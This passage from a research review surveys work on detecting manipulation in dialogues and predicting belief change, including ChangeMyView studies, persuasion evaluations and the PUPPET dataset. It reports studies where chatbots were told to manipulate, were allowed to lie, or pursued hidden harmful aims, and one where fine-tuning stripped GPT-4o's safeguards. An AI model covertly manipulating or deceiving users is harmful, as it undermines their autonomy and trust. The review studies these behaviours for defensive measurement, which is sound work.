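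Gao and colleagues tried the same method with three much smaller models on MentalManip, ReaMent and LegalCon, with mixed results. Without intent summaries, Phi-3.5 Mini labelled almost every film and web-video dialogue manipulative. The summaries made it more selective, which raised its macro F1 on all three datasets but lowered its accuracy on two. Qwen2.5-3B erred the other way, catching only 10% of the manipulative dialogues in ReaMent. Small models may infer intent too poorly for the summaries to help.

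Khanna and colleagues' method, SELF-PERCEPT, starts from behaviour rather than intent. It is named after self-perception theory, the idea that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. In the first stage, the model lists what each participant says and does, including non-verbal cues such as a sigh, and looks for mismatches between words and actions. In the second, it uses the list to infer attitudes and name any manipulative techniques.

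With GPT-4o, SELF-PERCEPT raised accuracy on MultiManip from 0.27 with a plain question to 0.42. Giving the model examples instead produced 0.39, or about seven fewer correct answers across the 220 dialogues. On MentalManip, SELF-PERCEPT scored 0.45, compared with 0.35 for chain of thought and 0.11 for a plain question. These scores are lower than the ones for intent summaries because the model had to name the techniques as well as spot manipulation.

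The size of the improvement is uncertain. Half of the MultiManip dialogues are harmless, so if accuracy means an exact match across the whole dataset, always answering "no manipulation" would score 0.50. The published F1 (0.37) is also inconsistent with the published precision (0.31) and recall (0.20), since F1 can't exceed both.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues combined intent summaries with training. On LegalCon, Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 0.609 with a plain question and 0.667 with either five examples or intent summaries. Accuracy rose to 0.731 when the researchers added specialised agents, all running on a version of Mistral trained on LegalCon. One agent detects manipulation, another identifies the manipulator and techniques, a third collects evidence, and the last combines their answers. Intent summaries did no better than five examples, so training the model and dividing the task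 among agents probably account for most of the gain.

### Training a small model on extra examples

Labelled conversations are expensive, so several teams use a large model to make better use of the ones they have. Gao and colleagues' method, MentalMAD, uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher for student models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The teacher first makes new dialogues by taking two with the same label, picking out lines that do different things (such as a request and a threat), and recombining and rewriting them. It then revises the result so that the label still fits. Three evaluators read 200 of the new dialogues. For 186 of these, at least two evaluators thought the label still fit.

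The teacher then writes explanations for the student to learn from. Explanations of why a dialogue is harmless tend to lack detail because they mostly list what is missing, such as threats, deception or blame. The teacher therefore also writes a deliberately wrong explanation for each dialogue and critiques it, which gives the student more specific material in the harmless cases.

The student model trains in three phases. The first includes all three tasks: critiquing wrong explanations, explaining the right label, and giving a bare yes or no. The second drops the critiques, and the third keeps only the yes-or-no answer. In a test on ReaMent with MiniCPM3-4B as the student, accuracy was 79.7% with this order and 75.1% with the order reversed. Without the extra dialogues, it was 76.0%.

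The next table gives accuracy in per cent for another student model, Phi-3.5 Mini, on three test sets that contain only dialogues with reliable labels. The share of manipulative dialogues in each test set determines the first row.

| System | MentalManip | ReaMent | LegalCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "manipulative" | 69.1 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat, plain question | 72.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
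| Phi-3.5 Mini, plain question | 70.0 | 71.7 | 55.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, intent summaries | 66.4 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, trained on the labels | 74.1 | 74.5 | 59.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, trained with MentalMAD | 76.8 | 81.2 | 86.1 |

GPT-5 Chat, a 2025 model, barely beats giving the same answer every time on the film and web-video dialogues. The small model trained with MentalMAD beats it on all three datasets, by the most on LegalCon. MiniCPM3-4B scored even higher on LegalCon, at 91.3%. That is suspiciously high, because the model matched the final labels more often than the annotators matched one another (their kappa of 0.68 corresponds to raw agreement of about 85%). The final labels are cleaner than any one annotator's, which may explain the high score. But the model may also have relied on cues other than manipulation, such as the difference between a Supreme Court argument and a television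 show.

*Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues, 2025) adds information to existing dialogues instead of creating new ones. The researchers had a reasoning model mark the manipulative lines in each MentalManip dialogue ten times, and a second model summarised the ten attempts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first to find those lines and then to classify the whole dialogue. Its accuracy was 0.826 on the dialogues with unanimous labels, compared with 0.768 for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the labels alone. A detector that points to particular lines would also be more useful to someone being manipulated than one that only classifies the whole dialogue. However, the researchers checked only a sample of the marked lines by hand and tested the classifier only on film dialogues.

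In these comparisons, each detector was trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, so it could benefit from whatever was peculiar to films, courts or web videos. Good scores on these three datasets therefore don't show that a detector will work on another. In the closest thing to a test of transfer, Wang and colleagues trained models on seven existing datasets about toxic language or mental health and tested them on MentalManip. None did notably better than a model without this training that was given a good prompt. One model, trained on hateful comments on Fox News articles, flagged no manipulative dialogues.

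### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Researchers can set an AI speaker's aim and observe how it behaves. In ChatbotManip, annotators judged 84% of conversations manipulative when researchers instructed the chatbot to use a named manipulative tactic, 75% when they instructed it only to persuade, and 10% when they instructed it to be helpful.

That last result suggests that 2024 models did not separate persuasion from manipulation very well. The breakdown by tactic is weaker evidence. Annotators found gaslighting in 56% of the conversations with instructions to persuade, but the definition they used covers making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the speaker. A blunt but honest correction could fit that definition. The annotators' agreement on gaslighting was also only 0.38.

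Contro and colleagues also tested detectors on these conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 for detecting whether a conversation was manipulative, and a small trained model had 0.81. Always answering "manipulative" would score about 0.82, so the small model had learned little of use for this task. Averaged over this task and detecting each of the seven tactics, both models scored close to 0.6, which the researchers consider too low for real monitoring.

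The Attempt to Persuade evaluation avoids having to define manipulation by choosing topics where the goal itself is harmful. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torture and mass murder.

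For each statement, one model is told to persuade a user that it is true. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the two talk for three rounds. After each of the persuader's messages, a judge (also GPT-4o) reads the conversation and marks whether that message is an attempt to persuade. A separate model identifies refusals. The judge ignores whether the simulated user changes its mind, because an argument that fails on one listener may work on another.

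All ten models in the main comparison tried to persuade on every harmless topic. On the most harmful topics they differed widely in the first round:

- GPT-4o made an attempt in a majority of cases.
- Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30%.
- o3, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused on subjects such as human trafficking and torture.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but one comparison is still useful. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, yet refused all 100 when the researchers turned the same topics into direct requests for help. Its safeguards were much better at blocking help with a harmful act than at blocking attempts to talk someone into it. They were also easy to remove. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to weaken them, it tried to persuade in 93% to 100%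 of cases across five kinds of serious harm.

The judge's yes-or-no decisions are fairly reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages that deliberately included many unusual cases, and the judge matched their majority vote 84% of the time (kappa 0.66). The researchers agreed with one another slightly less (kappa 0.57), and much less on harmless facts (0.15), perhaps because stating a fact and arguing for it look similar. When four other models replaced the judge, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics ranged only from 56% to 65%.

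However, the judge could not grade the strength of a persuasion attempt. To test this, the researchers told the persuader to write at a randomly chosen strength and asked the judge to recover the number. With two levels, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time. With 100 levels, it was right 2% of the time, barely above the 1% expected from guessing, and it repeatedly chose certain values, such as 85. The persuader may be partly responsible, since a model told to write at strength 63 may produce much the same message as one told to write at 70. An exact match on a 100-point scale is also a strict test. Whatever the cause, the researchers had good reason to ask only whether a message was an attempt to persuade.

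*CogManip* grades strength on a scale from 0 to 10. The model under test writes down its private thoughts before it speaks, and a middling score requires a strategy that appears clearly in both the thoughts and the words. The judge therefore has direct evidence of the speaker's aim, which a detector that protects a customer would normally lack because it would see only the words.

### Persuasion in everyday answers

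Most people who use a chatbot have not asked it to change their minds, and usually nobody has instructed it to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what five models do in that situation. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations in which users responded in 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. The models had only minimal instructions in some conversations and were told to be as persuasive as possible in others.

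Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques. To check the labels, two of the researchers had first annotated 53 replies. After discussing their disagreements, they reached a kappa of 0.847 with all decisions pooled and 0.597 with every technique weighted equally, which suggests that they agreed well on common techniques but less well on rare ones.

Of 7,657 replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health. By this standard, the chatbot's reasonable first answer about inflation also counts as persuasion, and a reply with no technique would hardly be an answer, so the high total is not alarming in itself. The researchers caution that a technique in a message does not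 make the message persuasive. The section "Whether detected tactics predict changed beliefs" addresses that question separately.

The differences between conditions are more useful than the total. Among 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained a technique, and people used negative emotion and personal testimony more than the models did. Length may explain part of the gap in the totals, since a long reply has more room for techniques than a short comment.

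Length is less of a concern when each model is compared with itself. An instruction to be persuasive raised the rate of logical appeals from about 69% to 77% and of framing by 18 percentage points. The share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%. A codebook that lists only forms of pressure would miss that drop, because it has no label for questions that help people think for themselves.

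## Predicting who will change their mind

To predict whether persuasion will succeed, researchers need records of people who did and did not change their minds. Much of the research has relied on a Reddit forum whose members announce when an argument has changed their view.

### ChangeMyView

On ChangeMyView, a person posts an opinion with the reasons for it and invites others to argue against it. The rules require the poster to write at least 500 characters of explanation and to reply promptly to challengers. When an argument changes the poster's view, the poster replies to it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains what changed.

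For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, dating from January 2013 to August 2015. The forum suits prediction because several people try to change the same poster's mind about the same claim, and the poster awards a "delta" to an attempt that works. In discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, about 30% of posters awarded a delta.

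In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. This advantage also held for people new to the forum, so experienced debaters replying faster does not fully explain it.

Success varied less regularly with the length of the exchange. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to succeed, but none of the 129 challengers who replied six or more times in an exchange with the poster alone won a delta. Tan and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may reflect futile insistence. The pattern may also arise partly because an exchange often ends once the poster is convinced, so the long ones tend to involve posters who have already rejected several arguments. A predictor can lower its estimate as an exchange gets longer, but on this explanation a challenger would gain nothing by stopping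 early.

### Matched pairs of replies

A comparison of all winning replies with all losing ones would mostly show which topics and posters are easy. Tan and colleagues therefore matched each winning reply with a losing reply to the same post, choosing the one that shared the most vocabulary with it. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of words in the two challengers' opening replies, without very common words such as "the". If each set has 40 words and they share 20, the similarity is 20/60, or 0.33.

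In one discussion, the poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they aren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. Another described driving at 65 miles per hour and coming up behind someone doing 40, with barely enough time to react. The second challenger won the delta. A predictor has to pick the winner from the text, and random guessing would be right half the time.

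The researchers trained classifiers on 3,456 pairs and tested them on 807 pairs from later months. One set of features measured how much the words of a reply overlapped with those of the post. Another described the reply's style, including its length, links, formatting, emotional intensity and hedges like "it could be the case". They left out the order in which people replied, because choosing whoever replied first was right for only 54.3% of the training pairs.

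| What the classifier uses | Opening reply | Opening replies cut to equal length | All the challenger's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | About 60% | 50% | About 66% |
| Word overlap with the post | 65% | About 64% | About 71% |

Longer replies won more often, which makes length a strong baseline. A classifier that used the individual words of the opening reply did no better than length, at 59.6% accuracy, while the overlap features reached 65.1%. These features kept almost all their accuracy when the researchers cut both replies to the same length, so they were not just measuring length.

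Winning replies tended to use different content words from the post but similar function words, such as "the" and "of". This may mean that they brought in new material in a familiar style. They also contained more links and calmer language. These are correlations, so adding links to a weak argument might achieve nothing.

A predictor with 65% accuracy picks the wrong reply in about one pair out of three. The task is also easier than prediction on the live forum, because every pair contains exactly one successful reply. On the forum, a predictor has to judge a single new reply, with no guarantee that any reply will succeed.

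### What a delta leaves out

A delta is a yes-or-no signal, so it doesn't show whether a poster abandoned a view, qualified it or only acknowledged a good point. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes between these three outcomes. If the man with £5,000 had posted on the forum, his shift from 40 to 58 might or might not have earned a delta.

The absence of a delta is even harder to interpret. Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019), in *Changing Views*, point out that a poster may be persuaded but stop commenting without giving a delta. An outsider can't tell that silence from boredom. A poster may also give a delta late in an exchange for an idea first raised in the opening reply. A dataset that counts only deltas given directly to opening replies would leave that reply out or record it as a failure.

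Dutta and colleagues trained a neural network on chains of comments to predict both whether a chain earned a delta and the score that other users' votes gave each comment. The votes provide many more training signals than the deltas do, but they reflect what bystanders thought of an argument, which may differ from its effect on the poster. The researchers therefore gave errors on the votes less than a third of the weight of errors on the deltas.

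Unlike most targets of persuasion, the posters have also agreed in advance that they may be wrong. Moderators keep the discussion civil, and most participants are English-speaking Reddit users. A customer talking to a sales chatbot hasn't asked anyone to change his mind, and he may not know that the chatbot is trying to. The forum's success rates therefore don't carry over to him, and its tactics may not either, since links to evidence probably work best on people who came looking for arguments.

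### Stories and curiosity

Later researchers used the same discussions to test features that word counts miss. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) examined whether comments that tell stories earn more deltas. Seven students labelled 620 posts and comments as containing a story or not, but their agreement was only 0.40 (Fleiss' kappa). The disagreement was systematic. The students fell into two groups with higher agreement inside each (0.50 and 0.61), and some were consistently stricter than others. The researchers therefore trained their model to predict the share of students who would see a story, instead of a single yes-or-no label.

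The students also rated features of the storytelling from 1 to 5. Some concern the text, such as agency (whether clear characters drive the action) and event sequencing (whether events follow an order in time). Others concern the reader's curiosity (caused by missing information about the past), suspense (caused by hints about what will happen next) and surprise (caused by something that makes the reader revise what they thought).

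Nabhani and colleagues scored 963,253 comments with the trained models and measured how the scores related to deltas, controlling for comment length and for differences between individual authors and posters. Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the odds of a delta change when a feature rises by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Overall degree of storytelling | 1.57 |
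| Curiosity | 1.82 |
| Suspense | 1.16 |
| Event sequencing | 1.06 |
| Agency | 1.03 |
| Surprise | 0.89 |

The first row comes from a separate analysis. Only about 1% of comments in the corpus earned a delta, so an odds ratio of 1.57 means a small absolute change in probability. If a comment started with a 1.1% chance, multiplying its odds by 1.57 would raise the chance to about 1.7%. That is useful for studying what correlates with persuasion, but a predictor would still have to predict no delta for almost every comment.

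The result for surprise depends on how the features are recorded. When the researchers recorded each feature only as present or absent, surprise was associated with more deltas (an odds ratio of 1.51) instead of fewer. They think a little surprise may help and a lot may disrupt the reader's engagement. Another possibility is that curiosity, suspense and surprise tend to occur together, which would make their effects hard to separate.

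Earlier studies of the forum, including one by members of the same team, found little or no advantage for stories. The new analysis measures stories more finely, but it doesn't use matched pairs. A comment with no story might be a full counterargument or a passing remark, and adjusting for length removes only part of that difference. People may also tell stories mainly on personal topics, where posters could be more willing to reconsider.

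### The target's traits and prior beliefs

Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the original post alone whether anyone would change the poster's mind. People who were shown two posts and asked which view was open to change did no better than guessing. A trained classifier reached an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.50 is chance.

The study found only a few signals, which were modest but interpretable. Posters who used "I" more often were more likely to change their minds, while those who used "we" more often were less likely to, perhaps because they were defending a group's view. Posters who used words such as "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" were also less likely to change their minds, and those who used "help" and "please" were more likely to.

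A poster's wording may reveal too little, so other researchers have used profiles. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used political debates from debate.org, a site that has since closed. Voters recorded which side argued better, and which side they agreed with before and after reading the debate. Many had also listed their age, gender, education, party, religion and positions on up to 48 political issues. Each vote could be for, against or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

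When judging which side argued better, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of voters in 60.5% of debates, while an individual voter agreed with the others 60.7% of the time. The other three models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, scored between 25% and 43%.

Predicting what a particular voter believed was harder. For 751 votes on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, the researchers gave models and paid crowdworkers the voter's profile:

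| Predictor | Voter's position before the debate | Voter's position after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 39.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4 | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Four language models combined | 45.9% | 46.9% |

A conventional classifier trained on the voters' traits and their positions on other issues did much better than the language models on the first task. Rescala and colleagues report its accuracy as 58.3% in one place and 55.3% in another, but both figures are well above GPT-4's. The profiles therefore contained useful information that the language models did not use. Adding the voter's positions on other issues to GPT-4's prompt changed its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

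These models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Even with newer models, this design would let a system predict people's later positions well without identifying anyone who changed, because someone who supported the death penalty before a debate probably still supported it afterwards. Belief shift avoids this problem by subtracting the earlier rating, so Shen and colleagues' test of belief-shift prediction, covered in "Whether detected tactics predict changed beliefs", is a better guide to whether profiles help.

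### Language models as stand-ins for people

If language models reacted to arguments as people do, researchers could test messages on them without recruiting anyone. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) tested whether they do, using 3,016 pairs of opening replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta directly and the other had not. Eight models played the original poster, read the replies one at a time, and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

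Agreement with the real posters was only slight, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half the replies had earned deltas, so these figures correspond to accuracies of about 54% and 59%. They are not directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' 65%, because Tan's classifiers were trained on the forum and chose the better of two replies, which is easier than judging one alone. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the test, so later models may do better.

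The models made about the same number of errors, but of different kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted roughly 84% of the replies that had persuaded people and 75% of those that had not. GLM-4.7 accepted about 38% and 27%, respectively. Testing messages on Gemini would therefore make far more of them seem persuasive than testing them on GLM would.

The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so averaging several of them would probably not remove the error. To find the source of the error, Chen and colleagues related the decisions to features of the text. People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But a reply whose vocabulary differed more from the post's was more likely to persuade a person (an odds ratio of 1.15 per standard deviation) and less likely to persuade a model (0.91). The human result is consistent with Tan and colleagues'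 finding from the same forum. Confident wording was also associated with persuading people, but had no clear relation to the models' decisions.

Another language model labelled each reply for appeals to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters and, on average, 24% of the models. This was the largest gap in the study, but it is based on only about 60 replies, or about 1% of the total. Replies that combined all three appeals were more common, at 15% of the data, and persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of the models. Combinations that included a credibility appeal consistently persuaded the models more often than they persuaded posters.

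The wording of the task had an even larger effect. When the researchers asked the same models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more sceptical. Under the original wording, Gemini wrongly accepted unsuccessful replies in 37.6% of all its judgements and wrongly rejected successful ones in 8.0%. When it judged as an observer, those rates were 8.6% and 38.2%. The arguments were the same, so estimates of their persuasiveness should not have changed this much.

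This may be because a model playing the poster receives the argument as a message from a user, and training has made models inclined to agree with users. Taking the observer's view brought most of the models' textual preferences closer to people's, but it did not make the models accurate, and they now tended to reject too much instead of accepting too much.

### A rating after every message

Deltas and before-and-after ratings record where a person ended up. They don't record how the person got there. Suppose the investment conversation had four persuasive messages, and two customers rated the statement about investing before the first message and after each one:

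| | Before | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 40 | 62 | 60 | 59 | 58 |
| Second customer | 40 | 41 | 42 | 57 | 58 |

Both have a belief shift of +18. But if message 1 was about inflation and message 3 was about the Friday deadline, an argument moved the first customer and pressure moved the second. Someone who saw only the first and last ratings could not tell them apart. (The numbers are invented.)

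For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues built a platform called PersuasionTrace to collect such ratings. They analysed 255 completed conversations, each with a different participant. The participant rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued for it if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. The researchers allowed GPT-5 to lie and told it not to hedge. The participant rated the statement again after each of GPT-5's messages.

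The 255 conversations fall into five groups. In 106 of them, participants chose a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Another 32 used standard debate topics, 24 took place by voice, and 84 included extra questions about related beliefs. The remaining nine were controls, in which GPT-5 talked about an unrelated subject. Participants in the first three groups moved significantly further in GPT-5's direction than the control participants did, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the control group was so small.

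Moore and colleagues looked for patterns in the 84 conversations with extra questions, all of which were about social media. An algorithm sorted the participants into a group of 44 who moved about 4 points on average and a group of 40 who moved about 44 points. People in the second group tended to shift a long way early and then drift partway back. The average across both groups was about 23 points, which was typical of neither.

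It is less certain that two groups exist than their averages suggest, because the researchers set the algorithm to find two, and it would have split any set of ratings this way. The researchers acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved in total, and that finding subtler patterns would require more data.

The tactics in the messages explained little about how much people changed their minds. In the 32 standard conversations, people moved less when GPT-5 relied more on its own credibility, and the relationship ran in the same direction in 750 debates from an earlier study. Logic and emotion had no clear effect in either dataset. The credibility result in the 32 conversations was barely statistically significant, but it is a further reason not to trust a simulated target that finds credibility especially convincing.

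Asking for ratings frequently can affect the answers. Someone who has just answered 42 may answer 42 again to appear consistent, or may think harder about a question because it keeps coming up. The ratings also show only which message came before a change, so if that message combined social proof, scarcity and guilt, researchers could not tell which of the three had worked.

### Simulating the target's beliefs

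Moore and colleagues used their data to test a simulated target that represents its beliefs explicitly as a Bayesian network, in which the probability of one belief can depend on others. For the claim about social media, one supporting belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span.

To build each network, one language model proposes four related beliefs and the links between them. Another estimates the probability of each of the 32 ways the four beliefs and the main claim could be true or false. The researchers calculate the strength of each link from these estimates and remove beliefs that have no path to the main claim. They did this for 27 topics.

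Each time the persuader writes, a language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores how strongly each argument supports the persuader's side (p), how relevant it is to a given belief (r), and how much it uses logic, emotion and credibility. Each simulated person responds to only one of those appeals, and the scores for the appeals determine the argument's overall force (φ). The simulator then calculates

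f = (φ / 3) × r

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

The value of u runs from −1, for an argument that works entirely against the persuader's side, to +1, for one that fully supports it. These values determine a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the argument changes the odds of the belief:

LR = 1 + f × u, if u is above zero

LR = 1 / (1 + f × |u|), if u is below zero

Suppose the persuader argues that social media make people stupid, and the simulated person gives the belief about attention spans a probability of 0.40. An argument with φ = 2, r = 0.9 and p = 0.9 gives f = 0.6, u = 0.8 and LR = 1.48. The simulator multiplies 0.40 by 1.48, leaves the 0.60 for "false" unchanged, and rescales the two to add up to 1, which raises the probability of the belief to about 0.50.

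The change then affects the main claim. If the claim has a probability of 0.7 when the belief about attention spans is true and 0.3 when it is false, the claim's overall probability rises from 0.46 to 0.50. These numbers are also invented. Finally, a language model uses the updated beliefs to write the simulated person's reply.

Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two ordinary language models playing the target, one of which had the network in its prompt but did not use the update rule. They first tried a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". This repetition moved both ordinary models further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, it moved the target by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. The network simulator moved less for repetition than for GPT-5, as it should, because a bare assertion has little effect under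 the update rule.

The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. The six persuaders were five recent language models and mere repetition. Repetition ranked first against one ordinary model and second against the other, but last against the network simulator. This matters when training a persuader against a simulated target, as "How the goal of countering persuasion differs from predicting it" explains.

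Evidence that the network simulator resembles real people is weaker. GPT-5.4 rated the simulator's conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, conversations with real participants 80.0, and those with the ordinary models about 64. But Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt a language model's judgment of how people respond to arguments.

In a stricter test, the researchers gave each simulator a real participant's starting beliefs, then compared its final beliefs and belief changes with those of people who had started from similar positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network simulator and 0.145 for both ordinary models. Comparing real participants with one another in the same way gave an error of 0.151. These differences are tiny, and the test covered only one topic. The network simulator handles empty repetition much better than the ordinary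 models, but it has not yet been clearly better at predicting how far a particular person will move.

### Forecasting before the outcome is visible

A success predictor is most useful while a conversation is still going on. Freeborn and colleagues tested prediction at this stage by cutting ChangeMyView discussions off at a random point and asking two Llama 3.1 models how likely the poster was to change their mind. Each model answered with a number k from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted into a probability, (k − 1) / 9.

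The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a delta and 0 for none. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.312 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.282, both worse than that baseline. Rescaling the answers using a small amount of data improved the scores to 0.238 and 0.236.

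That was still slightly worse than the reference forecast, which gives every discussion the same probability. The published results imply that the reference scored about 0.231, which a constant forecast would get if about 64% of the test discussions ended in a delta. At that rate, always predicting a delta would give an F1 of 0.78, about the same as the larger model's 0.776 after rescaling. The models may therefore have learned little beyond how common deltas were in the sample.

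Freeborn and colleagues then labelled the replies for ten strategies, mostly with language models, and added the labels to the forecasts. They report a marked improvement but give no score. Admitting that the other side had a point was the strongest sign of a delta, followed by showing empathy. Attacking the poster's assumptions and changing the subject were both associated with fewer deltas. Using logic and evidence was also weakly associated with fewer deltas, but the researchers warn that this label may include replies that mention evidence without using it well.

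They argue that conceding a point first makes a listener more willing to consider an argument. But the poster may already be softening, which may make it easier for the challenger to concede a point. In that case, concessions would still help predict who will change their mind, but making them would not necessarily help a challenger persuade someone.

Linear probes offer a cheaper way to follow a conversation turn by turn. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, the researchers passed each conversation through a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters and took the activations from one of its later layers. These form a long list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probe is equivalent to

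P(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. About 100 generated conversations for each outcome were enough. If the language model is already running, the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so a system could run it after every turn.

The probe responded appropriately to refusals. In one donation dialogue from *Persuasion for Good*, its estimate fell sharply when the target wrote "I just can't see doing that". But it rose at the end, when the speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes, even though the target had not changed their mind.

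The researchers measured AUROC after each turn in two kinds of conversation. In the donation dialogues, which average 20 turns, it was highest at turns 8, 10 and 12, when targets usually say whether they will give. In conversations generated by GPT models, it stayed low until the last few turns and then jumped, reaching 1.0 on the second-last turn. Targets in these conversations tend to stay doubtful until the end and then announce a decision.

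When a transcript ends with "All right, I'll sign up", a system can get a perfect score just by recognising that the target has agreed. A single score for whole conversations mixes this easy task with the hard one of predicting agreement beforehand, and that score will be highest on data where the last message always reveals the answer. The peak in the donation dialogues has the same problem earlier in the conversation. A fair test would cut each conversation just before the target first states a decision. Cutting at a random point, as Freeborn and colleagues did, removes only some of these giveaways.

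The donation test has a second weakness. Both datasets contained too few failed attempts, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by detecting which dialogues GPT-4.1 had written, without learning anything about persuasion.

Other probes in the same study estimated the target's personality. Classifying targets as unpersuaded when these probes rated them very disagreeable or very neurotic identified many of the failures by turns 3 to 5, with few false alarms. However, the neuroticism probe may have been detecting refusals rather than a stable trait that predicts them. In the example that prompted the test, it rated the target most neurotic in exactly the turns where they said they did not want to donate.

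## Whether detected tactics predict changed beliefs

Three studies from 2026 measured both manipulative tactics and outcomes, and in each one the tactics explained little of the outcome. The reason is less clear, because noisy ratings and poor labels can hide a real link. If manipulative tactics do change people's minds, beliefs should change most in the conversations that a detector flags, and developers could then estimate a chatbot's influence from transcripts alone.

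### Detectors and belief shift in PUPPET

Shen and colleagues' PUPPET dataset contains 1,035 advice conversations. Participants gave ratings before and after talking to GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the chatbot. Each version had a hidden harmful aim, a hidden beneficial aim or no aim beyond balanced advice, and either used the participant's profile or ignored it.

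In the four versions with a hidden aim, the software drew three tactics at random from a list of 17 before each reply, and the chatbot used one of them or none. The harmful aim roughly doubled participants' odds of shifting towards the harmful belief. Across all six versions, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. They compared the scores with the absolute size of the belief shift, so a shift of −18 counted the same as one of +18.

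| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with size of shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 (PersuSafety) | 0.137 |
| Any unethical strategy (PersuSafety) | −0.023 |
| Manipulation (MentalManip) | −0.022 |
| Manipulation (the courtroom study, CLAIM) | 0.039 |
| Lying (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |

PersuSafety and AI-LieDar test how language models persuade and lie. Only the persuasiveness rating correlated statistically significantly with the size of the shift in belief, and its correlation of 0.137 explains only about 2% of the variation. The test used only the earlier projects' prompts, so it provides little evidence about small detectors trained on labelled conversations, like those in "Telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion".

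### Could the test have missed a link?

The sample was large enough to detect all but a weak correlation. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.06 either way, so the highest plausible value for the CLAIM prompt is about 0.10.

Noise is a more serious possibility, because it pulls correlations towards zero. The usual approximation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the shift)

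where reliability is the share of the variation that isn't noise. Belief shifts can be quite noisy because each one combines the errors in two ratings. If people's ratings varied by a standard deviation of 11 points even when their views stayed the same, about half the variance in PUPPET's shifts would be noise. If the labels were equally unreliable, the observed correlation would be half the true one. The CLAIM prompt's 0.039 would become about 0.08, and its highest plausible value about 0.20, which is still weak.

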